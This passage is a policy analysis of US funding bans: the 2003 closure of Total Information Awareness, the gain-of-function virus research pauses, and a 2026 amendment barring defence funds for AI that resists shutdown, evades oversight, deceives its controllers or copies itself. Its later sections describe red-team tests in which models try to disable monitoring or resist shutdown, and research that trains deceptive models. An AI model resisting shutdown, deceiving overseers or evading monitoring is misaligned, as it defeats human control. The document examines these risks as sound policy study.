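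Lunt offered to adapt her software for ARDA's own data mining. She told Sniffen that ARDA's officials "don't want to get into any area Congress doesn't want to fund". But ARDA was already paying for data mining, the kind of research that had alarmed Congress. If its officials meant what they told her, the ban discouraged ARDA from funding her safeguard but not the technology it was supposed to control.

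Sweeney's privacy software for Bio-ALIRT lost its funding even though Congress had expressly allowed DARPA to continue Bio-ALIRT, so the wording of the ban cannot explain the loss. DARPA had paid to develop the software but not to test it in public use. Sweeney showed it to officials from several other agencies, who she said "came through with zero dollars". That autumn Congress had also said, in the annual law authorising intelligence programmes, that safeguards should develop alongside data mining tools and "not as an afterthought", but this did not help either researcher find a sponsor.

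### The case that the restriction worked

Wyden thought the ban had succeeded, and said "The lights are out" after the final vote (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, Government Executive, 2003). DARPA lost the programme, and the law confined the surviving tools to foreign targets. Nobody has shown that an agency broke that limit. Williams (2006) wrote in *The Total Information Awareness Project Lives On* that use of the transferred tools in the NSA's domestic surveillance "has not been proved", and the documents obtained by the National Journal do not show it either.

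This is weak evidence that the limit held, since the NSA would neither confirm nor deny what it could do. A ban on TIA's tools also would not have stopped the agency from using other tools to search Americans' communications. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that President Bush had authorised the NSA to eavesdrop without warrants on people in the United States, and the administration claimed that the Constitution allowed this. Williams cites a 2004 GAO survey that found 199 federal data mining projects in operation or development, even though the survey left out most classified ones.

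At first, the restrictions also forced the Pentagon to disclose more. Wyden's amendment produced a public report with budgets, schedules and a review of the privacy laws that might limit TIA. Section 8131 reduced disclosure because the work it spared moved into the classified budget, and by 2006 Wyden had to ask whether Poindexter's projects still existed. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the closure "a positive first step", but said in IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA* that it drove the government's data mining "underground".

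The National Research Council was more critical, concluding that Congress had pushed the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions and blocked money for privacy research. The claim about legal restrictions is overstated, because section 8131 also limited how agencies could use the tools. But outsiders could not easily enforce those limits when they did not know which tools existed.

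### Safety research inside a programme that Congress closes

AI safety research could be lost in the same way if it shares a budget with hazardous training. Suppose Congress closes a Pentagon programme that both trains dangerous models and pays people to evaluate them. An intelligence agency that wants the models may take over the training under a classified exception. The evaluators would have to find another sponsor, and officials might turn them away because their work sounds like something Congress has banned.

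Congress could reduce this risk by funding the safety work separately before closing the programme. It could also make safeguards a condition of any exception. In 2003, for example, it could have let intelligence agencies keep TIA's search tools only if they also paid to finish and test the privacy software. Any law that restricts military AI, including the 2026 proposal, will face similar pressure for a classified exception. A public list of the exempted projects would at least let outsiders see whether the safety work was transferred with them.

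## The pause on funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House announced the pause without a vote in Congress, and federal agencies applied it to their own grants and contracts. It halted 21 projects, ten of which later received permission to continue. In five of those ten, scientists were trying to make MERS more dangerous to mice so they could test vaccines and drugs. A review system replaced the pause in December 2017, and in July 2026 the government banned federal funding for a much broader category of research.

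### From ferrets to a funding pause

Biologists use the term "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such experiments are routine and harmless. The term entered policy debates in 2011 because of two projects on H5N1 bird flu, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Critics thought the findings were not worth the risk that an altered virus would escape.

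Flu researchers agreed in early 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and the voluntary halt lasted more than a year. The health department then introduced a special review for some bird flu projects. Federal laboratories had several accidents with dangerous microbes in the summer of 2014. None involved gain-of-function work, but they made officials less willing to trust laboratories with it.

On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses better at causing disease or spreading "in mammals via the respiratory route". Scientists could still test natural viruses, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. In a list of questions and answers, the U.S. Government (2014) added that the pause did not cover computer models, or experiments on isolated virus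 genes that produced no infectious virus.

This test depends on the result a reasonable person would expect, whatever the researcher's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* obscured this by saying the pause covered projects whose "intent" was to enhance a virus. Under a test of intent, a scientist could still receive a grant for a study of immunity that would predictably create a deadlier flu virus as a by-product, whereas the official wording would have blocked the funding. The official wording was also narrower than the "could lead to" clause on small nuclear weapons, because it did not cover possibilities too remote for people to reasonably anticipate.

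Because the pause was an executive decision, the administration could set its own exceptions. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". No official had that power under the 2011 ban on NASA's work with China. An official who wrongly approved a flu grant would have defied the White House but probably would not have broken the Antideficiency Act, because Congress had not withheld any money.

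### Finding the projects

NIH first identified 18 projects that might meet the definition and wrote to the scientists in charge. Dennis Dixon, an official at NIH's infectious disease institute, described the process to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the government's outside advisers on risky biology. A programme officer reviewed each project first, followed by an internal committee, the institute's leadership and finally the director of NIH. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record Dixon saying that the reviewers relied on earlier results to decide what a new experiment was likely to produce.

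The first letters led some scientists to worry that the pause covered the routine monitoring of flu viruses, which health agencies use to spot dangerous new strains. NIH sent everyone a second letter explaining that it did not. Agencies stopped research under contracts, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes the pause as applying to "new or continuation funding", so a grantee who carried on could still lose the next instalment.

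Other agencies reviewed their own work and decided that the pause did not apply. A committee at the CDC cleared its internal projects, which concerned vaccines and resistance to antiviral drugs. The Department of Agriculture cleared its bird flu research because the work used poultry and the pause covered only effects in mammals. That reasoning follows the text of the pause closely. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who wanted stricter controls, questioned the CDC's decision at the NSABB meeting. The CDC may also have been right, but its own staff had made the decision and published no account that Lipsitch could check.

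The final number of halted projects was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. This is a tiny part of federal medical research. But Mark Denison, who studied coronaviruses at Vanderbilt University, told NSABB that the pause had a significant effect on the few laboratories involved.

### A virus that is worse for mice

The pause affected Ralph Baric, a virologist whose group studied MERS, because of an ordinary problem in drug development. Scientists test a vaccine by giving it to some animals and not to others, exposing them all to the virus and comparing how ill they become. MERS does not make mice ill, so the comparison would not show whether a vaccine worked. Baric was changing the virus's genes so that infected mice would become as sick as people do. When NPR asked if he was making the virus more dangerous, he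 replied, "If you're a mouse, the answer is probably yes," in a report carried by the radio station WFDD.

A mouse is a mammal, so his project met the definition. The government had a good reason to refer to mammals in general. Scientists can't deliberately infect people with a deadlier virus to see if it spreads, so they have to judge the danger from animals. A flu virus that starts to spread between ferrets may also have become better at spreading between people. But a virus that adapts to mice may become no more dangerous to people, and the definition covered both results.

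Coronavirus researchers made this argument at a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in December 2014, saying their changes were unlikely to make the virus worse for humans. They could have been wrong, because an adapted virus might have unexpected properties. But the argument persuaded Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments. He noted that nobody was trying to make MERS or SARS more contagious in people and called for an end to the pause on coronavirus work, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

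NIH kept the pause and exempted individual projects. Matthew Frieman, a virologist at the University of Maryland, learned the day after the meeting that his MERS experiments could continue. *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported exemptions for five studies involving MERS in mice and two on influenza. The final total was five for each disease, according to New York Times figures cited by TheBlaze (2017).

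Officials granted the MERS exemptions on public health grounds. The disease had already made hundreds of people ill in the Middle East and killed many of them, and researchers had no good animal in which to test treatments. But the best argument for letting the work continue was that it posed little extra danger to people, and low risk was not a criterion for the exception. A scientist whose experiment was harmless but not urgent would have had to persuade officials that it fell outside the definition of the paused research.

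Fouchier remained under a stop-work order. He told NPR that he had not applied for an exemption but had asked the government to define the experiments of concern more precisely, so that he could continue his other work. Kawaoka said in an email quoted by the radio station KBIA (2014) that he would pause studies of H5N1 transmission that the government had already approved.

### More dangerous than what?

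The word "enhanced" raised a separate problem, because an experiment can enhance a virus only in comparison with another virus. NIH had to choose that comparison when it examined a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists on the project had built chimeric viruses, which combine genetic material from more than one virus. They started with a bat coronavirus called WIV-1 and added parts from others.

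Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, obtained the letter that NIH's infectious disease institute sent about this work. In it, the institute asked whether two of the chimeric viruses were more pathogenic or transmissible in mammals than "wild type SARS-CoV", the virus behind the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004. An altered virus could be much more harmful than the bat virus it came from and still be less harmful than the SARS virus, so the answer could be no even if the experiment had increased the danger.

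The institute also relied on the grantee, EcoHealth, to say whether the pause covered its work. It asked when the viruses had been created, what properties they had and what research would remain without the gain-of-function parts. This was a reasonable way to begin, since the scientists knew their experiments best, but they stood to lose money if they said the pause applied.

In mid-2016 an NIH committee allowed further coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan institute. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* argues that the members relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that strongly criticises this research, but it bases its account on government emails, which appear to show an informal discussion among a few scientists at the agency funding the work. Even if the committee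 made the right decision, such a process would have made it hard to convince anyone of that afterwards.

### The argument over benefits

The government used the pause to study whether the research was worth the risk. It expected to have a new policy in less than a year, but took three years and two months. NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a risk and benefit assessment that ran to about 1,000 pages. Fouchier had predicted that a numerical analysis would be "close to impossible" and that the decision would still depend on somebody's judgement. He was at least partly right, since the consultants could compare the risks of different experiments but could not estimate the absolute risk of any of them, because laboratories had collected too little data on accidents.

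Supporters of the experiments argue that flu viruses mutate constantly, so it is useful to know which mutations would let bird flu spread among people. Health officials could then watch for those mutations in wild birds and begin preparing vaccines early. When the pause ended, Samuel Stanley, who chaired NSABB but was speaking for himself, said in WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) that it might have "delayed vital research", and that he considered nature "the ultimate bioterrorist". According to the same report, scientists worried that the work would move to foreign laboratories outside American funding rules.

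Lipsitch doubts that the knowledge is that useful. An experiment can show that one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, but every strain in nature is different, so health officials may learn little from it about the next one. He also thinks scientists should look harder for safer methods. Some already exist. James Paulson of the Scripps Research Institute planned to test mutations in weakened viruses, and Kawaoka's team spent part of the pause studying flu mutations in a system with no live virus. Kawaoka still wanted to repeat his tests in live viruses afterwards.

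NSABB took a position between the two sides. A working group draft of its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra review. These were studies whose resulting virus would probably both spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. The group thought some studies should not take place at all, and it wanted oversight to cover private research as well as federal grants.

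*Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) described invented research projects that the advisers could try to classify, to help them find the limits of this definition. The exercise was sensible, but it came 17 months after the pause began. If officials had tested the original wording on a few real grants in 2014, they would probably have found the mouse problem before stopping the MERS experiments.

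### Review in place of the pause

In January 2017 the White House told departments to set up a review for the most dangerous projects, and in December the health department adopted its version and lifted the pause. The new definition largely followed NSABB's. It applied to an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", according to *Update on Federal Policy Development for Gain-of-Function Research*, a presentation by an NIH official (Wolinetz, 2017). A project needed review if scientists expected it to create, transfer or use a microbe whose enhanced form was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. A MERS virus that had adapted to mice would normally fall outside this definition, so scientists would no longer need an exemption to work on it.

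The drafters also wrote the definition so that natural viruses did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and neither did viruses that scientists modified while monitoring outbreaks or making vaccines. Vaccine makers, for example, often need a strain that grows quickly, and they could develop one without first justifying it to a committee.

If a project did meet the definition, experts outside the funding agency reviewed it before the agency could fund it. Their eight criteria included sound science, benefits that justified the risks, and a laboratory able to handle an accident. The virus also had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, which ruled out creating a virus that was unlikely to arise in nature. Scientists had to show that no equally effective method was safer.

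Lipsitch thought scientists could meet the last criterion too easily. For example, if they ask whether a specific strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so no safer method is equally effective. He told CIDRAP that the framework was "a small step forward" (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

Inglesby praised the outside review but thought the exception for monitoring outbreaks might be a serious weakness, because a scientist's reason for creating a dangerous new strain does not change what happens if it escapes. He also complained that the framework did not explain how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits or decide that a laboratory was competent. He wanted agencies to publish their experience with the system. Michael Osterholm, a former NSABB member, worried that the framework asked scientists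 to communicate results responsibly but did not say when they should withhold details that somebody could use to make a weapon.

The review could therefore be criticized as both too narrow and too secretive. It was narrow partly by design, because the 2014 definition had stopped work that few people feared. The secrecy was harder to defend, because the board could have published its reasons for approving or rejecting a project without the laboratory details. Scientists could then have learned from earlier decisions what the board would accept.

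### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

In 2024 the White House adopted a new policy that combined the review of pandemic pathogens with older rules on "dual use" research, whose results could help someone do harm. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace it and suspending federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH issued notices in May and June to tell scientists how it would carry out the order. The second covered terminating projects as well as suspending them.

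Officials took 14 months to produce the replacement policy. The White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Eight days later, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

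*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any biological agent, including those that attack crops and livestock. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread or resist treatment, and changing which species or tissues it can infect. Agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

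Research that only "could potentially" produce such an outcome falls into a second category, which an agency may fund after an independent body reviews the work and recommends that it go ahead. The policy gives no figure for a substantial risk, so funding depends heavily on how that body separates the two categories. A mouse-adapted MERS virus would clearly infect a new species. It is less clear whether it could harm society, and under a footnote, officials are to weigh the possible benefit for treatments. The research would probably need an outside review, though the government exempted the same kind of work in 2014.

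| Rule | What brought a project within it | Likely treatment of MERS adapted to mice |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Expected to make one of three kinds of virus more dangerous in mammals | Stopped, then exempted |
| 2017 review | Expected to involve an enhanced microbe likely to spread widely and cause serious illness in people | No special review |
| 2026 policy | A possible or substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, with harm to society | Outside review before funding |

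The policy requires lead scientists to state in writing whether their proposals meet either definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If funded work is later found to meet a definition, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A scientist who reports a harmless project will probably lose only time, so a cautious scientist will report anything doubtful or choose a safer subject.

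Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this is deliberate. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes her as saying the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Reardon that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The agencies had not yet written the detailed rules, so his objection is easier to support than Gronvall's claim about motive. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

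Under the older lists of regulated microbes, a scientist could make an unlisted microbe dangerous without review. The policy fixes this problem. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of biology societies, notes that the policy bases review on the possible consequences of research. But a list is much easier to apply, since anyone can check whether a microbe's name is on it.

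In early October 2026 the new system was still incomplete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish their rules, which would put the deadlines in mid-October and mid-November. But the policy's opening pages allow 180 days for the rules, or until January 2027. The projects that NIH flagged in 2025 remain on hold until the review body is set up and the rules are published. Some had already been on hold for over a year when NIH published the policy.

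### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly restricted where federal money for virus research may go. A December 2022 law, now section 6627 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, bars the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign entities in "countries of concern". The 2026 policy relies on the same section for its list of foreign institutions that may not take part in federally funded research. Congress has also used riders to bar money for the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which some members suspect of causing the Covid-19 pandemic through a laboratory accident.

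Officials can apply a rider of this kind without predicting an experiment's result, because they only need to know who would receive the money. But it also blocks funding for harmless work at Wuhan, and it doesn't restrict funding for dangerous work elsewhere, such as in Wisconsin, even when the experiment is the same.

Senator Rand Paul's proposed Risky Research Review Act would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board within the executive branch, and agencies would need its approval before funding high-risk research. This would address the complaint that NIH judged projects it wanted to fund. The 2026 review body is also independent, but it only makes recommendations to the funding agency, and a later administration could abolish it without asking Congress. Paul's board would be harder to abolish, but if Congress wrote a poor definition into the law, that would also be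 harder to correct.

According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, the government needs further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. In the meantime, the policy uses federal grants to influence privately funded work. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report risky projects even if somebody else pays for them. An organisation that takes no federal money need not comply, but under the policy, ignoring the rules could count against a later application for federal funding.

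### Judging research by its expected result

A test of expected results is easier for a grants officer to apply than the Dickey Amendment, because she can often tell from a proposal and earlier experiments whether a virus is likely to become more dangerous. NIH's reviewers worked this way in 2014. The method is weakest for new kinds of experiments, which have no earlier results and may most need a careful decision.

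The test also needs to specify who must be in danger and the starting level of danger. The 2014 wording treated harm to mice as harm to people, and it allowed NIH to compare a modified bat virus with SARS. A ban on AI training that is "reasonably anticipated" to make a model more dangerous would have both problems. It could cover a researcher who deliberately trains a harmful model to measure a risk, and a developer could escape it by comparing its new model with the most dangerous existing one.

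NIH moved quickly for a federal agency when it exempted the first MERS projects two months after stopping them, but those scientists had unusual advantages. They were few, MERS was already killing people, and a well-known critic of risky research supported them. Eleven of the 21 halted projects never received an exemption. A team without these advantages may lose its staff while it waits for an exemption, even if officials eventually grant one.

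The 2017 framework better protected work that nobody wants to stop. Officials excluded vaccine production and outbreak monitoring from the definition, so scientists could continue without first proving that their research was urgent. Inglesby's objection still applies, because a dangerous virus made for monitoring is as dangerous as any other. A case-by-case review for AI would face the same choice, but the government could at least decide which safety projects may continue before it issues the first stop-work order.

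## The 2026 proposal to bar defence money for AI that escapes human control

In June 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina Democrat who had introduced the gun research bill a year earlier, proposed an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. It would have stopped the Defense Department from paying for advanced AI systems that can improve themselves, resist shutdown, deceive the people responsible for them or copy themselves without human authorisation. The amendment had no exception for safety research, and its wording probably covered most large AI models. The House seems never to have voted on it.

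### What the amendment covers

The revised text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026), combines a review with a ban. The defence secretary would have 180 days to report to Congress on catastrophic and other significant risks from the department's use of advanced AI, and another 30 days to publish an unclassified summary. The review would have to cover systems that resist shutdown and technical ways to switch them off.

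The ban forbids spending money to "procure, develop, deploy, operate, or make available for use by the Department of Defense" four types of AI system. Two are defined by how the military would use them. The first is for domestic surveillance that would normally need a warrant or would break privacy rules, and the second is for releasing nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons with little or no human control. Another type covers any advanced system that the secretary has determined to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control".

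The broadest part of the proposal applies without a decision by the secretary. It covers an advanced system that is designed for any of the behaviours below, demonstrates that it is capable of one, or "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" engage in one without human authorisation.

| Behaviour | Limits in the text |
|---|---|
| Improving its own capabilities repeatedly | The improvement must be "material", and a person must authorise each one |
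| Resisting shutdown, evading oversight or deceiving its controllers | Deception must be "material"; resistance and evasion count even if they fail |
| Moving to new computers, acquiring large resources or copying itself | Routine scaling within limits that people have approved is allowed |
| Entering or damaging critical infrastructure networks | None, apart from the need for human authorisation |

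The restriction applies to money authorised by the defence bill and to any other money available to the department. The usual presumption that a rider expires after a year would not apply, because the restriction would be part of an authorising law. The amendment also requires the secretary to certify every year that the bans remain "appropriately calibrated to current risk", which would make little sense for a one-year restriction. The secretary can recommend changes to Congress but cannot grant a waiver.

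### Counting attempts that fail

Foushee's first draft covered successful resistance. The revised draft of 23 June covers resistance to shutdown and evasion of oversight "regardless of whether such resistance or evasion is successful". There is a good safety argument for this change. A model that tries to disable its monitoring software and fails has shown the same tendency as one that succeeds. It may have failed only because the software was well protected, and a more capable version might succeed.

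But researchers often set up situations in which a model might try to resist shutdown. They put the model in a simulated office, give it a goal, tell it that somebody plans to switch it off and record what it does. The test is useful because the model can misbehave without harming anyone. Under the revised wording, one failed attempt in such a test could count as a demonstration that the model is capable of resisting shutdown. The text sets no minimum frequency and does not distinguish between a simulation and a real military network.

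This would give a company that sells models to the Pentagon a reason to avoid difficult tests or keep the results private. A competitor that never looked for the behaviour would have nothing to disclose. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by running the same tests on every model before buying it, but the ban on listed behaviours does not require testing.

The new wording also treats deception differently, because the phrase about success refers only to "resistance or evasion". A person who sees through a lie has not been deceived, so a model caught lying to its supervisor might fall outside the words on deception. An official could still describe the lie as an attempt to evade oversight.

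### The secretary's determinations

The revision added a procedure for deciding which systems pose an unacceptable risk to human control. Within a year of enactment, the secretary would have to write regulations setting criteria, a standard of evidence and a testing protocol. The developer would receive notice of a proposed determination and a chance to respond, and the department would have to reassess each determination at least every two years.

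These are sensible protections. They address some complaints about the government's decisions on virus research, where scientists did not know how reviewers would apply the rules. A two-year limit also suits AI better than a permanent list, because developers may learn to correct a fault.

However, the procedure applies only to the secretary's determinations, not to the separate, broader ban on listed behaviours. Suppose the department tests a model that once tried to evade oversight, hears from its developer and decides that the risk is acceptable. The ban would still apply because the model had demonstrated a listed behaviour. A contracting officer would have to decide whether the ban covered the model, and could be investigated for breaking the Antideficiency Act if an auditor later disagreed. The developer would have no right to notice, and nobody would have to reassess the decision.

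The ban would also make it hard to reassess a system. Once the secretary has found a system too risky, the department may not pay to "operate" it, but officials would normally need to run it again to find out whether its developer had fixed it. They could use the developer's results or tests by an agency outside the department, but they would then depend on somebody else's work for a decision about military risk.

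### A low threshold for "advanced" AI

The bans on loss of control apply only to an "advanced artificial intelligence system". The amendment defines this as one trained with more than 10²³ (a hundred billion trillion) FLOP, or one that performs well enough on benchmarks chosen by the secretary. The published PDF lost the superscript and shows the number as "1023", but Foushee must have meant 10²³, because an ordinary laptop can do 1,023 operations in far less than a thousandth of a second.

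By the usual formula for training compute, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion fragments of text, reaches the threshold:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Many people can run a model of that size on a single good graphics card. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion fragments, so the same formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the threshold. A hundred AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could reach the threshold in about a month, and frontier developers use far larger machines.

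A low threshold has one advantage, which is that it allows for developers finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A limit set near today's largest models would soon miss some dangerous ones. The secretary can also use the benchmark test to include a small model that performs unusually well, but not to exclude a harmless large one, because a model qualifies if it meets either test.

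Because the threshold excludes so few systems, the list of behaviours has to separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. The threshold also applies to the compute used to train the system, not the compute used in the funded project, so a university team that downloads a large model and studies it on one chip for an afternoon would still be operating an "advanced" system.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

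The ban on self-improvement depends on the term "material capability enhancement", which means a modification that significantly improves a system's performance on established benchmarks or gives it a new ability. The definition excludes several routine methods:

- Fine-tuning, or further training, on additional data.
- Training a model on people's preferences, within its "existing capability range".
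- Automatic adjustment of training settings, such as how much the parameters change at each step.
- Temporary adaptation while the model is running, such as giving it documents to consult.

The secretary can exclude other standard methods by regulation. Developers use software to automate parts of ordinary training, and without these exclusions, an official might treat a program that chose better training settings as an AI system improving itself.

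The exclusion for preference training is much narrower than a general safety exception, even though preference training is also a common method of alignment research. The term "material capability enhancement" appears only in the ban on self-improvement, so the exclusions do not affect the ban on systems that resist shutdown or deceive their controllers. A project that used preference training to make a deceptive model honest could still break that ban, because the researchers would have to operate a deceptive model.

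Even for self-improvement, the exclusions cover only methods that "do not materially alter the system's capability profile". A researcher may not know whether a method meets that condition until training ends. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand computer programs might slightly improve its coding or might give it a useful new skill. If it gained a new skill, the exclusion would not apply, whatever the method was called.

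The text also sets stricter approval rules for self-improvement than for copying. A person can approve general limits in advance for routine scaling, which covers running more copies of a model when demand rises, but must authorise each material improvement separately. A department therefore could not approve an automated research programme once and leave it to produce successive models. A human team could still train a much more capable model, as long as the finished model could not engage in the listed behaviours.

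### No protection for testing

The amendment has a savings clause, which lists activities the section does not affect. The clause protects the use of AI for cyber defence, threat detection and network monitoring. It also preserves the secretary's authority over lawful foreign intelligence and leaves the department's existing directive on autonomous weapons in force. It does not mention testing, alignment research or red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave.

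A court might treat the lack of an exception for safety research as deliberate, because when Congress lists some exceptions, judges often infer that it meant to leave out others. The foreign intelligence exception also resembles the one that applied when Total Information Awareness was closed. Search tools survived under that exception, while the privacy research lost its funding. Under the 2026 proposal, an intelligence programme could argue that it may keep using a risky model, but a defence-funded team trying to make the same model safer would have no such exception.

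Foushee plausibly meant to cover only systems the armed forces would use. The section's title refers to risks from the department's "use" of AI, and the words "for use by the Department of Defense" could apply to every verb before them. On that reading, the department could not pay a company to develop a deceptive model for military planning, but it could pay a university to train one for study. If the words apply only to "make available", "develop" and "operate" have no such limit, and the university project could lose its funding.

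Her amendment also requires the review to recommend ways for the department to "rigorously test and evaluate" AI, and orders the secretary to write a protocol for testing loss of control. A judge would be reluctant to conclude that Congress had both ordered a testing protocol and banned the spending needed to use it. This is the best argument for the narrower reading, but it applies most strongly to tests that the department carries out under the new law. It is weaker for academic interpretability grants, because nothing in the section orders the department to fund them.

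Foushee's other proposals around the same time suggest that she did not want to stop safety research. On 24 June she filed an amendment to H.R. 9363, a bill before the House science committee, to add testing that advances the "explainability and interpretability" of AI systems (*Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, Foushee, 2026). A second amendment to that bill (Foushee, 2026) added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to one of its lists. Her amendment of the same title to another bill, H.R. 9334, would have let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, fund universities and nonprofits to study and test AI risks. A restriction on defence funds would not normally cover that agency's money.

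A judge may give little weight to what one member wrote for other bills, and a grants officer may never see those drafts. The phrase "without human authorization" does not settle the question either. A researcher who tells a model to try to escape has arguably authorised the attempt, but the ban applies to a system because of what it could do without permission, and one authorised test would not change that.

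### Would the ban cover current frontier models?

Nearly all frontier models exceed 10²³ FLOP, so whether the ban covers a model depends on its behaviour. One published test from 2026 in which the model tried to evade oversight without permission could be enough to trigger the ban, even if the attempt failed. Whether the ban applies would then depend partly on how hard the testers looked and what they chose to publish, not just on how the model behaves in ordinary use.

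Many models could fall within the ban even without such a finding, because the ban covers what a system could do after "reasonably foreseeable" modification. Researchers already train models to deceive so that they can study deception. Anyone with access to a capable model's parameters could probably do something similar, and an official could hardly call this unforeseeable when scientists have published the methods. Officials could therefore cite this research as evidence for restricting ordinary models.

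The word "could" caused a similar problem in the 1993 restriction on research into small nuclear weapons. Foushee's wording is somewhat narrower because the use or modification must be reasonably foreseeable, much as the 2014 virus pause applied to expected results. But the behaviour itself need not be likely. A court might reject the widest reading and decide that a modification is foreseeable only if the department plans it or an enemy could realistically carry it out.

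If officials applied the ban literally, the department might have to stop using most advanced language models. Senior officials would look for a narrower reading to keep the products that commanders want, so a literal reading is unlikely for those products. A small research project on deceptive models might have no senior official to argue for it. Its proposal would also describe the banned behaviour openly, so a cautious grants officer would notice the proposal sooner than a contract for an ordinary office assistant.

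### The amendment's fate in the House

The House considered the defence bill under a structured rule, which lets members offer only the amendments the Rules Committee selects. The Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* explains that the committee works with the majority party's leaders. The House rejected the first rule for the bill by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June, according to Legilist, a site that tracks legislation. In July the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed another rule, which again limited members to the amendments printed in its report.

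Foushee's amendment was apparently not among those chosen for debate. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the chosen amendments, is mostly in alphabetical order and goes from Representative Foster to Representative Fry without including Foushee. The Rules Committee had numbered her proposal 1143, so the committee had far more amendments than the House could debate. Her exclusion is therefore only weak evidence that the committee objected to this restriction.

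The House did adopt several AI amendments by voice vote, according to the Cloakroom's list. They provided for a report on AI-powered attacks, a strategy for expanding military use of AI, an assessment of data centre security, and voluntary guidance for AI contractors on espionage and insider threats. Representative André Carson's amendment called for public summaries of reports on the department's policy for autonomous systems. These amendments add information or planning, but none stops the department from buying a system because of how it behaves.

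The House also accepted a ban on blockchain networks from countries of concern. Deciding whether a product came from one of those countries is much easier than deciding whether a model might deceive its operators. A company can use ownership records to challenge a decision about a product's origin, but a dispute about deception would require agreement on how to test for it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the Senate's version of the defence bill in June by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). At that point the Senate's version was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

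The Senate committee took a different approach to military AI. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's bill emphasised human judgement and responsibility in the use of autonomous weapons, but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Such rules govern how soldiers use a weapon, but do not necessarily stop the department from developing an AI model that resists its operators.

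### The unfinished defence law

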